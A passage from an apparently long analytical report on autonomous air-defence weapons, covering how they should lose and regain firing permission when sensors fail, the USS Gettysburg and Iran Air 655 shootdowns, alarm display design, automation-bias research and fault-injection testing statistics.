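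Slow restoration also helps the enemy. Under the 20-second rule, a one-second burst of interference suspends the weapon's permission for 21 seconds, so brief bursts can be almost as effective as continuous jamming and may be harder to locate. But with instant restoration, Oktenli stresses, an enemy who can decide when the signal clears can influence when the weapon is allowed to act. Losing time is clearly the lesser harm for the munition near the village, but it may be fatal for the ship, so an enemy must not be able to switch off the ship's defence by jamming an input that the defence doesn't need to recognise a missile.

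### One mistaken attack or many

A bad rule for restoring permissions would be in every weapon that runs the same software. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) defines a system's damage potential as the harm it could do before a person corrects a failure. This depends on how dangerous the weapon's task is, how quickly it attacks, how much ammunition it carries, how far it can reach and how long correction takes. An operator who must approve each shot can stop after the first mistake, whereas an autonomous weapon might continue until it runs out of ammunition.

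Two designs can have the same average error rate but very different chances of making many mistakes at once. Suppose an army launches 200 munitions in each operation. In the first design, each munition has an independent one in 1,000 chance of attacking the wrong target. In the second, there are no independent errors, but in one operation in 1,000 a particular pattern of interference makes the software restore permission wrongly, and all 200 munitions attack the wrong targets. Both designs average 0.2 mistaken attacks per operation. With the first, about 18% of operations include at least one mistake and fewer than 2% include more than one, whereas mistakes in the second always occur 200 at a time.

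Those 200 attacks could kill far more people than a commander had thought possible, and the other side might take them for a deliberate escalation. Testing would also be less likely to reveal the flaw, because the second design behaves well until the triggering conditions occur. Scharre gives the example of eight American F-22 fighters that lost all their onboard computer systems as they crossed the international date line on their first deployment to the Pacific. Nobody had found the problem in testing, although the crossing was foreseeable.

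A lost data link increases damage potential because it lengthens the time until someone can correct the weapon, which for the munition may be the rest of its flight. This is a reason to remove more permissions when the link fails, even if every sensor still works. Designers can also limit the damage by restoring permission to only a few weapons at first, or by capping the number of automatic shots before an operator must confirm that the system is working. The ship's cap would have to be high enough for a mass attack, when stopping to confirm could let missiles through.

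People repeat mistakes too. The Patriot crews of 2003 had all learned to trust the same software. Work cites an analysis of the war in Afghanistan that attributed about half of the civilian casualties caused by US forces to misidentified targets. Human operators made most of those errors. Scharre accepts that a human check won't prevent every accident, but he argues for keeping a person involved because people can notice something going wrong and stop it, which limits how many times the error is repeated.

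His reasoning also applies to holding fire. If one kind of interference triggers the same degraded mode in every ship of a fleet, all of them may stop defending themselves at once, as the ten robotaxis stopped together. Adding more ships with the same software wouldn't help. Kröger and Brettin note that the nuclear industry similarly learned that extra copies of one backup design can't make failure extremely unlikely, so plants need backups of different designs. A fleet could likewise equip some ships with different sensors and separately written software, so that one burst of interference would be less likely to disable every ship's defences.

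## Telling operators which inputs have failed

After the software loses permission to fire, the crew can still order the same shot. If they don't know that an input has failed, they may act on the bad data themselves. This happened in December 2024, when an American cruiser fired at two American jets while its identification equipment was faulty and the people on watch believed it was working.

### The USS Gettysburg shootdown

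The cruiser USS Gettysburg carries the Aegis combat system, which connects a ship's radar, identification equipment and missiles. It was the air-defence command ship for the group around the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea, where Houthi forces in Yemen were launching drones and anti-ship missiles. Early on December 22, local time, the cruiser fired two SM-2 missiles at two F/A-18F Super Hornets returning to the carrier. The two people in the first jet ejected just before the missile hit, and both survived. The second missile passed one or two plane lengths behind the other jet. The cruiser also targeted a third friendly aircraft but didn't fire at it.

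The Navy released its heavily redacted 152-page command investigation in December 2025. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* and Marine Corps Times quote it at length. Sailors told the investigators that the ship's IFF failed often. They said that old replies stayed on the screen, replies in Mode 5, the encrypted successor to Mode 4, did not appear, and other replies did not match the tracks from Cooperative Engagement Capability (CEC), a network that merges radar measurements from several ships and aircraft. They also reported "spiral tracks", presumably false tracks that curled across the display.

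Other inputs that could have shown the jets to be friendly were also impaired. Link 16, the ship's main tactical data link, had performed badly for weeks. It went down for about three hours that evening but came back more than two hours before the shots. Bradley Martin, a retired Navy captain at the RAND Corporation, said in Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* that the ship also had defects in the system through which aircraft report their position and identity. Gettysburg had reduced its radar coverage so that its helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before firing. An E-2D Hawkeye early-warning aircraft overhead was also having radar trouble.

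The sailors on watch did not know that IFF wasn't working, because word of the failures had not properly reached them or their commanders. According to The Washington Times (2025), while the jets were flying back, a new team that did not know about the fault took over in the combat information center, the room from which the crew runs the ship's sensors and weapons. The investigation cites an "expectation and false belief" that Link 16 and IFF were working. The crew also thought that every friendly aircraft had already landed. The two jets appeared on their screens as "unknown", and the crew mistook them for cruise missiles.

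The Tornado shot down in 2003 also had an unnoticed IFF fault, but it was in the aircraft, where the Patriot crew could not have found it. On Gettysburg the fault was in the ship's own equipment, and some of its sailors had seen it repeatedly. CAPSS (2026), an Indian think tank, writes that the ship deployed with known problems in IFF, CEC and Link 16. A Business Insider article republished by Ubirata Online describes a "significant degradation" of the ship's core interoperability system that affected identification, track reporting and weapons coordination, and says the Navy identified it early in the deployment. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* (2025) repeats a claim that the identification systems broke down an average of 11 times a day, but doesn't name the account it relies on.

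Some people outside the cruiser realised the mistake almost at once. In the minute Gettysburg fired, a legal officer on the strike group's staff noticed "blue tracks", the colour for friendly forces, on a contact the group had been treating as an enemy missile. Someone then called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." The group's battle watch captain took almost five minutes to order a ceasefire.

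### Training, backup and cohesion

The Navy's public summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), does not mention IFF. It gives three causes: too little integrated training between the cruiser and the strike group, a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, and a lack of cohesion across the group. Forceful backup is the Navy's term for the duty to speak up, and if necessary step in, when a colleague or superior is making a mistake.

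The evidence for these causes is strong. Gettysburg had operated with the strike group on only seven of the 45 days before the shootdown. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025) adds that a shortage of refuelling ships had cut a planned ten-day group exercise to two days. The cruiser took no part in planning that night's strikes on Yemen, and members of its watch team did not understand when the aircraft would leave and return. A sailor who knew the return plan would have expected friendly jets near the carrier, whatever the IFF display showed.

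The investigation concluded that watchstanders across the group had enough information and time to prevent the shootdown. It also found that the admiral in charge of the strike group should have stopped the second shot, according to Task & Purpose. It judged the commanding officer's decision to fire wrong given the "totality of information available" to him, but acknowledged that earlier decisions, some beyond his control, had constrained him. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, wrote that he had failed to assess how much risk had built up from poor equipment and limited proficiency.

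The Aviationist writes that no mechanical failure contributed to the event, yet it lists the IFF malfunction among the reasons why the jets appeared as unknown. In the passage that TWZ quotes, the investigation instead counts the defects in IFF and the data links against the commanding officer, because he could have understood them and reduced their effect. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* (2025) reports that investigators also criticised the crew for relying too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology. A sailor who has not heard of a fault has less reason to doubt the screen, so part of that criticism belongs to whoever failed to pass on the fault reports. But the equipment had been failing for weeks, which was reason enough to ask about its condition.

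A Navy officer told reporters that the interoperability problem with IFF was not confined to cruisers and existed "across the board". More than 30 warships had taken part in sustained combat in the region, and the Navy had identified software problems in Aegis that put crews at risk. It has spent more than $55 million since the shootdown on correcting them and has started 15 training initiatives. The officials discussed repairs but did not explain how a crew will learn of any new fault.

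### What the display must show

A single green or red light for IFF would not have been enough on Gettysburg, because IFF can fail at several steps. The equipment has to send a challenge, receive the reply, show it on the screen and attach it to the right track. The ship's faults affected different steps, so each step needs its own indication. The middle column of this table is an inference from the sailors' descriptions.

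| Reported fault | What the crew probably saw | What the display should show |
|---|---|---|
| Old IFF replies stay on the screen | A reply where the aircraft used to be | The age of the reply, and no reply at all once it passes the age limit |
| Mode 5 replies do not appear | Nothing beside a friendly jet | "Mode 5 unavailable" |
| Replies do not match the CEC tracks | A track labelled "unknown", perhaps with a stray reply near it | "IFF not matched to tracks", with nearby unmatched replies marked |

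If a ship's display shows a blank where an aircraft's identification reply should appear, it can mean that nobody has challenged the aircraft, that the aircraft did not answer, or that the ship can't receive or display answers. Only an unanswered challenge is evidence about the aircraft, and it is weak evidence. Each case needs its own symbol so that the crew doesn't have to guess which one applies.

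The crew also needs the age and source of each reading behind a label. An old IFF reply can match the wrong aircraft, as in the earlier example of two aircraft on the same route. An operator might catch this error if the display shows "40 seconds" beside the reply instead of "valid". The source matters because another ship's "hostile" label may be a copy of Gettysburg's own.

When IFF fails, the crew needs to know both that it has failed and how the failure affects each track. Suppose that, from radar alone, the odds that a track is a missile are 1 to 4. IFF silence is 50 times as likely from a missile as from a friendly jet, so the software multiplies the odds by 50 and displays a probability of 93%. If IFF has failed, its silence is not evidence, and the probability is 20%. An operator who sees a yellow IFF light next to "93%" would have to work that out unaided during an attack. The software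 can do it instantly and show "20% without IFF" instead. It can also list the tracks whose labels have changed. If the fault affects four of the 30 tracks on the screen, the crew should see those four first.

The last item is what the system may no longer do. For the invented warship, a complete message could read: "IFF replies unavailable for 21 minutes. Four tracks changed to 'unknown'. Automatic fire limited to low, fast, approaching objects. Confirm identity by radio or with the carrier." The final sentence is included because, without another source of identification, the crew can only wait or override the restriction.

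On Gettysburg a person decided to fire, so limits on automatic fire would not have prevented the shots. A designer could also block manual launches at any track whose label depends on a failed input, but a crew that had correctly identified a missile from other evidence could then be killed because it was unable to fire. A reasonable compromise is a second confirmation that names the fault, such as "IFF has failed: fire at this unknown track?" This would take a few seconds, and some crews would learn to confirm without reading the message, particularly if it appeared in every engagement.

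A display also can't teach operators how the system works. Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, catalogued 28 air-defence systems and studied human-machine interaction in four that had shot down civilian or friendly aircraft. They conclude that an operator needs a working knowledge of how the system chooses targets and where it is weak, a sufficient understanding of the situation, and the capacity to scrutinise the system's decisions instead of over-trusting it. A status display can help with the last two. But a sailor who has never learned that the software treats a missing IFF reply as evidence of a missile will not see why an IFF fault matters. Bode and Watts consider rigorous training necessary but "not a panacea", because automation has left operators with only a few, extremely difficult tasks.

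### Iran Air Flight 655

An input-status display would have shown no fault on USS Vincennes, another Aegis cruiser, when it shot down Iran Air Flight 655 on July 3, 1988, killing all 290 people on board. The airliner had just taken off from Bandar Abbas in Iran for Dubai, while Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats. The US Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that the ship's combat system had worked as designed. The system's recordings showed the airliner climbing steadily and answering IFF challenges with a civilian code. But crew members reported a military code and identified the aircraft as an Iranian F-14 fighter, and some reported that it was descending towards them.

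The investigation offered an explanation for the military code. An IFF operator selects a small region, and the equipment shows replies only from there. This operator had apparently left the region over the airport at Bandar Abbas while the airliner flew on, so he may have read the reply of a military aircraft on the ground. The interrogator worked and the reply was probably genuine, but he attributed it to the wrong aircraft.

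The reported descent is harder to explain. The large screens in the combat information center did not show altitude, so sailors had to compare successive numbers on a small display to work out whether the aircraft was climbing. Later analysts have pointed to a change of track number. Vincennes first labeled the airliner 4474, the data network then replaced this with 4131, and 4474 went to a distant American military aircraft that was descending. Anyone who asked about 4474 could have received accurate data for that aircraft instead of the airliner. The investigation put more weight on stress and expectation, suggesting that sailors who thought they were under attack had unconsciously distorted what they read. Both explanations may be partly true, since people are more likely to see what they expect when a display is confusing.

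This adds three design requirements unrelated to failed equipment. The display should use an arrow to show whether an aircraft is climbing or descending, and it should mark where each IFF reply came from. The system should not reassign a retired track number until people have stopped using it. The display should also not imply that an identification is correct because the sensors are working. A row of green lights on Vincennes might have made the crew even more confident in the mistaken F-14 report.

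### Urgency, grouping and persistence

Aviation has had to solve a similar problem, because an airliner has hundreds of parts that can fail and usually only two pilots. US certification rules for large aircraft sort alerts into three levels by how soon the crew must respond, and MIL-STD-411, a US military standard for cockpit alerts, uses the same three names. The last column applies the levels to the invented warship.

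| Level | Response required under the aviation rules | Colour | Example on the warship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Immediate awareness and immediate action | Red | The crew is about to fire at a track whose label depends on a failed IFF |
| Caution | Immediate awareness and later action | Amber or yellow | IFF fails while friendly aircraft are in the air |
| Advisory | Awareness, and possibly later action | Any except red or green | A backup clock fails and the main clock still works |

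The alert level depends on the consequences of a fault, so a broken interrogator can trigger an advisory in port, a caution at sea and a warning seconds before a launch. A fixed level for each component would either alarm the crew needlessly in port or understate the danger in battle, though it would be simpler to program.

The aviation rules also require warnings and cautions to reach the crew through at least two senses, usually sight and hearing. On a warship, the designer has to check that an audible alert stands out, because sailors in a combat information center may already be listening to several voice circuits.

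Grouping alerts prevents one fault from filling the screen with messages. If a power failure disables the ship's camera, IFF and navigation receiver, a single message can name the power supply and list the three lost inputs. Guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) recommends a combined message when the crew must respond differently to several failures together than to each one alone. This applies to the warship, which may use its narrowest firing rule only when all three inputs are gone. The message still has to list the lost inputs, because "Power fault" alone would not lead anyone to question an unanswered IFF challenge.

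Poor grouping made alarms unmanageable at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, in 1994. According to Britain's Health and Safety Executive, two operators received 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes before an explosion, or one every 2.4 seconds. Nobody can read and act on messages at that rate, so the operators had little chance of finding the few that mattered.

Aviation rules let a pilot silence an alert's sound by acknowledging it, but under FAA guidance the message stays on the display for as long as the condition lasts. If the crew suppresses a faulty alert, the display must clearly show that they have done so. These provisions distinguish a fault that someone has noticed from one that has been resolved, since the two are easily confused.

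Gettysburg's IFF faults were intermittent, so showing only the current status is not enough. Suppose that an IFF fault lasts two minutes and recurs ten times a day at random. The equipment is out of order for 20 minutes a day, so a status light is green 98.6% of the time. Yet a four-hour watch has about an 81% chance of including at least one failure. The display should therefore keep a message after the input recovers, such as "IFF working now; failed six times in the last 12 hours". The crew can then ask for another source before relying on an IFF reply or the lack of one.

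### Handover at shift change

One operator's acknowledgement of an alert does not show that the next operator knows about the fault. If a sailor silences an IFF alert at ten o'clock and goes off watch at eleven, the incoming operator may hear no alarm and see only a small line of text among many others. At each handover, the software could present every open fault, and every fault that came and went during the last watch, for the incoming operator to acknowledge. The two operators could then read through the list together, with the incoming one repeating what each fault rules out.

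The offshore oil industry learned the importance of this from the Piper Alpha disaster. In July 1988, a night crew on the North Sea platform started a pump from which day workers had removed a safety valve, and the resulting explosions and fires killed 167 people. The public inquiry found that information about the missing valve had not passed properly between the shifts. As with the reports of IFF faults on Gettysburg, the paperwork existed, but the people who needed it did not have it when they made the decision.

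The timing of a handover also matters. The cruiser's watch changed while friendly aircraft were returning, when identification is most needed. A rule could delay the change until the aircraft have landed, unless fatigue would make waiting more dangerous than changing, or it could require both teams to stay until then. Both rules work only if someone knows the landing schedule, which Gettysburg's team did not understand.

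### Frequent false alarms

When faults are rare, even a fairly accurate fault test can produce far more false alarms than real ones. Evidence is mixed on the common concern that operators will then respond to alarms late or not at all.

In *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2007) asked people in a laboratory to perform a tracking task while an automated aid monitored for system failures. An aid prone to false alarms harmed overall performance more than one prone to missing failures. In *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) examined 495 alerts of possible collisions from real air traffic control and judged 45% of them false. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but the researchers found no sign that these controllers ignored true alerts or responded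 to them more slowly.

The controllers could tell a false alert from a real one because they could see the aircraft on their own screens and often acted before the alert came. A sailor can't tell by looking at an IFF interrogator whether its software is attaching replies to the right tracks. The laboratory result is therefore probably the better guide for sensor faults, although the best remedy may be to give operators a quick way to check alerts, as the controllers had. When an alert reports a failed interrogator, the system could automatically challenge a known friendly aircraft and display the result within a few seconds.

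In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), students monitored gauges in a simulated flight, some with an automated aid that pointed out important events and some without. When the aid failed to point out an event, the students who had it responded 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those who had no aid. This suggests that a fault display can make a crew less watchful for the faults it does not cover. The designer should therefore list the faults the system cannot detect as "not monitored" in the training material, and preferably on the display too.

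### Automation bias in aircraft identification

Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, ran a survey experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants identified aircraft as friendly or enemy and could change their answers after receiving advice from a human analyst or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most likely to over-rely on it, and the bias levelled off among those who knew the most. Participants' choices also depended on how difficult the task was and how competent the adviser was said to be.

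A short introduction to an identification system may therefore move operators from caution to overconfidence. The evidence is indirect, because the participants were members of the public with no lives at stake. The study also compared people who already differed in their knowledge of AI, so it does not show how training would affect them.

Organisations can also encourage or restrain the bias. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) compares the Army's Patriot with the Navy's Aegis and argues that the Navy's doctrine and training guarded better against over-reliance. The paper came out about a month before Gettysburg fired on the jets. The accident shows that the Navy's approach offers limited protection when a crew has had little joint training and has an inaccurate picture of its own equipment, though one accident does not refute a comparison of two services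 over decades.

### Experiments with reliability information

Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009) tested an aid much like IFF in *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System*. The aid could confirm a friendly soldier with a working transponder, and it labelled everyone else "unknown". Twenty-four participants decided whether to shoot at figures in a simulation, with and without the aid. Its reliability varied during the experiment, and the researchers told half of the participants how reliable it was.

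The researchers measured response bias, which is a person's readiness to shoot when the evidence is unclear. It differs from sensitivity, the ability to tell friends from enemies. A simple model shows how bias should change. Let r be the share of "unknown" targets that are hostile, and let the likelihood ratio be how many times more likely a given sight is from an enemy than from a friend. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, a person should shoot only when

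likelihood ratio > (1 − r) / r.

With an r of 60% the threshold is 0.67, and with 90% it is 0.11, so the participant should demand much stronger visual evidence in the first case. (If a wrongful attack is 50 times as bad as a missed enemy, the thresholds rise to about 33 and 5.6. These percentages are invented.)

Participants who knew the aid's reliability adjusted their bias more appropriately than those who did not. Their reliance on the aid correlated with their trust in it, but not with their beliefs about its reliability. Displaying a reliability figure may therefore have little effect if it doesn't change how much operators trust the label. Using reliability information well can also mean shooting more readily, when "unknown" really does indicate an enemy.

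Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson (2011) followed this with *Beyond Identity*, a study of how to display an aid's reliability. They compared a pie chart with a random mesh, a speckled pattern, and showed reliability either in the same symbol as the target's identity or separately. Participants engaged targets in a simulation in the first experiment and looked briefly at still scenes in the second. They relied on the aid more appropriately when one symbol showed both identity and reliability. They also distinguished friends from enemies better with the mesh than with the pie chart, though in the second experiment only at lower reliability levels.

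A separate equipment panel is a poor place for the only warning about a failed IFF. An operator deciding about a track is looking at the track, so its symbol should change as well, perhaps to a broken outline. The panel is still useful to whoever has to repair the equipment or hand over the watch.

The strongest results come from pilots. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, gave 30 instructor pilots an aid that detected ice on an aircraft and advised them how to respond. Each pilot flew 28 approaches in a motion simulator. Half the pilots knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the other half also saw its confidence change from moment to moment. Those who saw the changing confidence levels had fewer ice-related stalls, estimated the aid's accuracy better and were more likely to reverse their first response when it did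 not help.

Gettysburg's crew had to reverse a wrong decision between the first missile and the second. A confidence display helps operators do this only if the figure it shows falls when the input gets worse. A learned recogniser can still give a high confidence score when mud covers the lens, and an operator who trusted that score would do worse than one who had only an overall figure. A confidence display should therefore include the sensor's health check and show no figure if the check fails.

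*Supporting Decision Making and Action Selection Under Time Pressure and Uncertainty* (Sarter and Schroeder, 2001) reports an icing experiment in which 27 pilots each flew 20 simulated approaches. One group had no aid, one had a display of where the ice was, and one had a display of what to do. Both displays helped when they were correct, but when they were wrong, pilots did worse than with no aid, especially if the display gave instructions. For an identification system, this favours "IFF unavailable, unknown aircraft" over "engage". The exception is an instruction to hold fire where waiting is safe, because a mistake there would do little harm.

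More recent evidence is less encouraging about confidence scores in general. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*. On average, people working with AI performed worse than the better of the two working alone, with the losses concentrated in decision tasks. Whether the AI showed its confidence made no significant difference. Designers therefore can't assume that displaying a confidence score will improve decisions, although most of these experiments did not involve a sensor that had just failed, and an average over many tasks can hide a benefit in some of them.

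### Using a warning within a minute

The crew of the invented warship has about 47 seconds to decide on a missile flying at 300 metres per second. Suppose an operator takes five seconds to notice an IFF alert, ten to read it, 20 to work out which tracks it affects and 30 to reach the carrier by radio. That total of 65 seconds is too long. If the software has already marked the affected tracks, the total falls to 45 seconds, leaving two seconds to decide. Against a missile three times as fast, the whole decision has to fit into about two seconds, so the crew must have settled beforehand what the ship may do without IFF.

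The experiments support part of this. In the study by Neyedli and colleagues, participants who saw a scene only briefly could use reliability information when the target's symbol showed it, and McGuirl and Sarter's pilots used a changing display while flying. Both groups knew in advance that the aid was unreliable and what the display meant. None of the experiments tested whether a tired team could notice an unexpected IFF fault, understand its effect on one track and overrule a commander within a minute.

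Gettysburg's equipment had been failing for weeks, so the crew had much more than a minute to learn about the fault. If the incoming watch had started with a list of those failures and the jets' return times, they could have arranged another way to confirm each aircraft's identity before it appeared on the screen. Even after the first missile, a watch that knew IFF was faulty would have had a reason to hold back the second.

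## Testing a system with its sensors degraded

A tester can find out whether a crew would notice a failed IFF by making it fail on purpose during an exercise, a method called fault injection. In the invented air-defence battery, a small test program between each sensor and the targeting software can remove, delay, bias or corrupt the sensor's messages.

The details of an injected fault determine which safeguard it tests. Suppose the test program delays an IFF reply by four seconds. If the program keeps the original time stamp, the battery should reject the reply for exceeding its two-second age limit. If the program also moves the time stamp forward by four seconds, the reply appears fresh, and only another check, such as a comparison of positions, can reveal the error.

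The tester needs to run each scene twice, once with the fault and once without. If the battery holds fire in a single faulty run, it may have detected the fault, or it may have been about to hold fire anyway. The tester also has to write down the correct response before the run. This is easy with a specification that lists which permissions the system loses when each input fails. Without one, engineers may decide afterward that whatever the system did was reasonable.

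### Simulation, hardware benches and test ranges

In a simulation, the targeting software is real but the sensors, aircraft and weather are computer models. Each run costs little, and a tester can safely check how a battery that has lost its IFF responds to an airliner. But a simulation includes only the conditions its programmers put in. For example, they may model mud as an even layer on a lens, when real mud dries in streaks.

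The starting conditions can also hide a fault. If every run in a simulation of 3,000 ten-minute attacks starts with the clock at zero, the range gate never shifts by more than about a metre, even though the runs total 500 hours, far longer than the Patriot battery at Dhahran had been running.

On a hardware bench, engineers connect the battery's real computers, displays and cables and feed them artificial signals. This can reveal problems that a simulation doesn't show, such as a processor that falls behind when a failing sensor floods it with error messages. A crew can also sit at the displays. The signals usually enter after the antenna or lens, however, so the bench doesn't test those parts. It also wouldn't have revealed the misalignment of the unit that shot down Flight PS752, because the test program supplies the bearings on a bench, so they don't depend on which way a vehicle is parked.

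A test range adds real weather, dirt and vibration, and crews who have just moved their equipment. A friendly jet could repeat the circumstances of the Tornado shootdown by switching off its IFF and descending towards a battery whose launchers are disabled. But range trials are slow and expensive, and strong jamming can disturb aircraft and phones outside the range. Albon (2025), in *Pentagon unit seeks Ukraine-like conditions for drone testing*, reports that most commercial firms lack access to places to test under field conditions, and that the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the US military, wants to change that.

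CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, recommends adapting test-safety rules to AI-enabled and autonomous systems, because a failed test poses a different risk to life when nobody is on board. Adapted rules could make range trials cheaper. The savings would be larger for trials without live warheads, since a weapon acting on false camera images is still dangerous to people on the ground.

### How many trials are enough

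The battery has five main inputs: radar, camera, IFF, satellite navigation and data link. If each can be normal, lost or wrong, there are 3⁵ = 243 combinations.

| Inputs at fault | Combinations | Trials, at 3,000 for each combination |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 3,000 |
| One | 10 | 30,000 |
| Two | 40 | 120,000 |
| Three | 80 | 240,000 |
| Four | 80 | 240,000 |
| Five | 32 | 96,000 |

Limiting the tests to at most two simultaneous faults leaves 51 combinations and 153,000 trials. The figure of 3,000 comes from a standard calculation. If the true chance of a wrongful attack in one trial is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean record would happen only 5% of the time:

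p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 / n.

If 3,000 trials produce no wrongful attack, the upper bound on the probability of one is about 1 in 1,000 per trial, at 95% confidence. Every trial must include an aircraft that the battery should not attack, because a trial with only hostile missiles can't produce a wrongful attack.

A simulator running one trial a second finishes all 153,000 trials in 43 hours. A single bench that needs five minutes per trial takes about a year and a half, running day and night, and a range running 20 trials a day takes 21 years. The number of combinations also grows quickly as the fault categories become more detailed. If the tester divides "wrong" into delayed, biased and corrupted, each input has five possible states, and there are 181 combinations with at most two faults.

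Even a good system can easily make a wrongful attack during testing. Suppose the battery's true rate of wrongful attacks is 1 in 10,000, ten times better than the bound. It would still have a 26% chance of at least one wrongful attack in 3,000 trials, so this would happen in about 13 of the 51 combinations. With one wrongful attack, it takes about 4,740 trials in total to support the same bound of 1 in 1,000. The test plan should therefore state beforehand how many extra trials follow a failure. Otherwise testers can repeat a set of trials until one has no wrongful attacks.

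Whether an error rate of 1 in 1,000 is good enough depends on how often the fault occurs. If each of the 41,000 coalition flights in a month of the 2003 war gave a battery one chance to make a mistake, and IFF was not working 1% of the time, an error rate of 1 in 1,000 during the fault would mean an average of 0.4 wrongful attacks a month, in addition to those that occur when IFF works.

Testers can run fewer trials on rare combinations. With 300 clean trials for each of the 40 double faults and 3,000 for each of the other 11 combinations, the total falls from 153,000 to 45,000. The bound for double faults loosens to 1 in 100, which may be acceptable if they occur on one mission in 10,000. This reasoning applies to faults caused by worn-out parts but not to jamming, because an enemy who learns which two faults confuse the battery will try to cause both.

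Testers can also save effort by putting several faults into each run. For five inputs with three states each, 11 well-chosen runs cover every combination of states for every pair of inputs. This finds crashes quickly, but the runs average about three faults each. The first fault may already have made the software withdraw permission to fire, which would hide any mistake in how it handles the others.

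### Simulated trials and independence

The 3/n rule assumes independent trials, and simulated runs often aren't independent. If a program has no random element, 3,000 runs with identical inputs count as one trial. More realistically, 3,000 runs might come from 30 recorded scenes, each with 100 variations in noise. A common correction divides the number of runs by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of runs per scene and r is the correlation between runs of the same scene. If r is 0.5, the 3,000 runs are equivalent to about 59 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from 0.1% to about 5%.

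All the runs also share the simulator's mistakes, so adding more runs doesn't reduce the risk from those mistakes. Suppose there is a 2% chance that the simulator leaves out some real effect, such as glare on a wet lens, that would make the battery attack wrongly in one case in 20. That possibility alone contributes an average risk of 0.02 × 0.05, or 1 in 1,000.

Only comparison with real equipment can reduce the simulator's error, and live trials are too few to rule out a low rate of wrongful attacks. Sixty live trials without a wrongful attack put an upper bound of about 5% on that rate, at 95% confidence. Live trials are more useful for checking quantities the simulator predicts for every run, such as how many seconds the battery takes to detect a fault. If the simulator predicts three seconds and the real battery takes nine, a few trials will show the difference.

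Leaving triple faults out of the tests also assumes that inputs fail independently. If each of the five inputs fails independently on 2% of missions, three or more fail on about one mission in 13,000. If a single source of interference also blocks IFF, satellite navigation and the data link together on one mission in 1,000, triple faults become about 14 times as frequent. USS Gettysburg had trouble with its IFF, its data links and its radar coverage on the same evening.

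Testing all 80 triple faults would add 240,000 trials, but testers can run only some of them. Engineers can list the parts that the inputs share, such as an antenna mast, and inject the failure of each one. Six shared parts would add only six combinations to the 51. The list will miss any shared part that nobody has noticed, so it is worth also testing a random sample of the remaining combinations in simulation, where extra trials take few resources.

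### What a reviewer should measure

A reviewer judging a system should ask for at least five measurements besides the number of wrongful attacks, because that number would be zero for a weapon that never fires.

| Measurement | How to take it | How the result can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Time to detect a fault | From the injection to the first correct alarm | The average leaves out faults that the system never detected |
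| Attacks begun before detection | Count launches at tracks that depended on the bad input | The scenes contained few targets |
| Rate of abstention | Share of tracks left unclassified, with and without the fault | One overall rate hides which types of object the system gave up on |
| Permissions held at each moment | Log every change with its time and cause | The log shows only the state at the end of the run |
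| The crew's knowledge of the inputs | Stop the exercise without warning, blank the screens and ask which inputs work | Most inputs work, so guessing scores well |

Leaving undetected faults out of the average detection time can make it much too low. Suppose the battery detects 95 of 100 injected faults in two seconds each and misses the other five throughout a ten-minute run. The average for the detected faults is two seconds. Counting each missed fault as ten minutes raises the average to 32 seconds, but even that is too low, because the missed faults would have gone undetected for an unknown time after the run ended.

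Detection time matters mostly because of what the weapon does before the fault is detected. If the battery launches automatically every 30 seconds on average during a heavy attack, a fault that takes seven seconds to detect will affect roughly one launch for every four such faults. A reviewer should also check whether the battery tried to abort missiles already in flight.

In an article for the Modern War Institute, Oktenli suggests that testers plot what the weapon has permission to do throughout an electronic attack, instead of asking only whether the attack fooled the classifier. The plot shows whether permission ends at the point the designers declared and whether it returns too early. Testers can also pulse the interference to see if the weapon switches back and forth, or change the software version to see if outdated evidence survives.

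For example, suppose a tester corrupts a loitering munition's position data from second 100 to second 300. The munition loses permission to attack at second 107 and regains it at second 320. It kept permission for seven seconds after the data went bad and took 20 seconds to regain it after the data recovered. Reviewers can compare designs on these two delays and decide which matters more near a village or in defence of a ship. The plot can't show whether the designers chose the right conditions.

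When asking the crew which inputs are working, the tester should score failed inputs separately. If only IFF has failed, an operator who says that all five inputs work would score 80% overall despite missing a failure that could kill somebody. The tester should also ask which tracks the fault affects, to check whether the operator understands what the warning means.

### DoD Manual 5000.101

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) took effect on December 9, 2024, and governs operational and live-fire testing of American AI-enabled and autonomous systems. Operational tests check whether a system works for its users in realistic conditions, and live-fire tests check how well it survives attack and damages its targets. The *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers earlier testing by developers.

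The manual requires test organisations to combine the live system with simulation so that they can explore failure states and learn how well the system performs when degraded, without endangering anyone. For example, a crew might operate a real radar while the computer adds artificial aircraft to the display. Test plans must also cover conditions that could push a system outside its expected limits.

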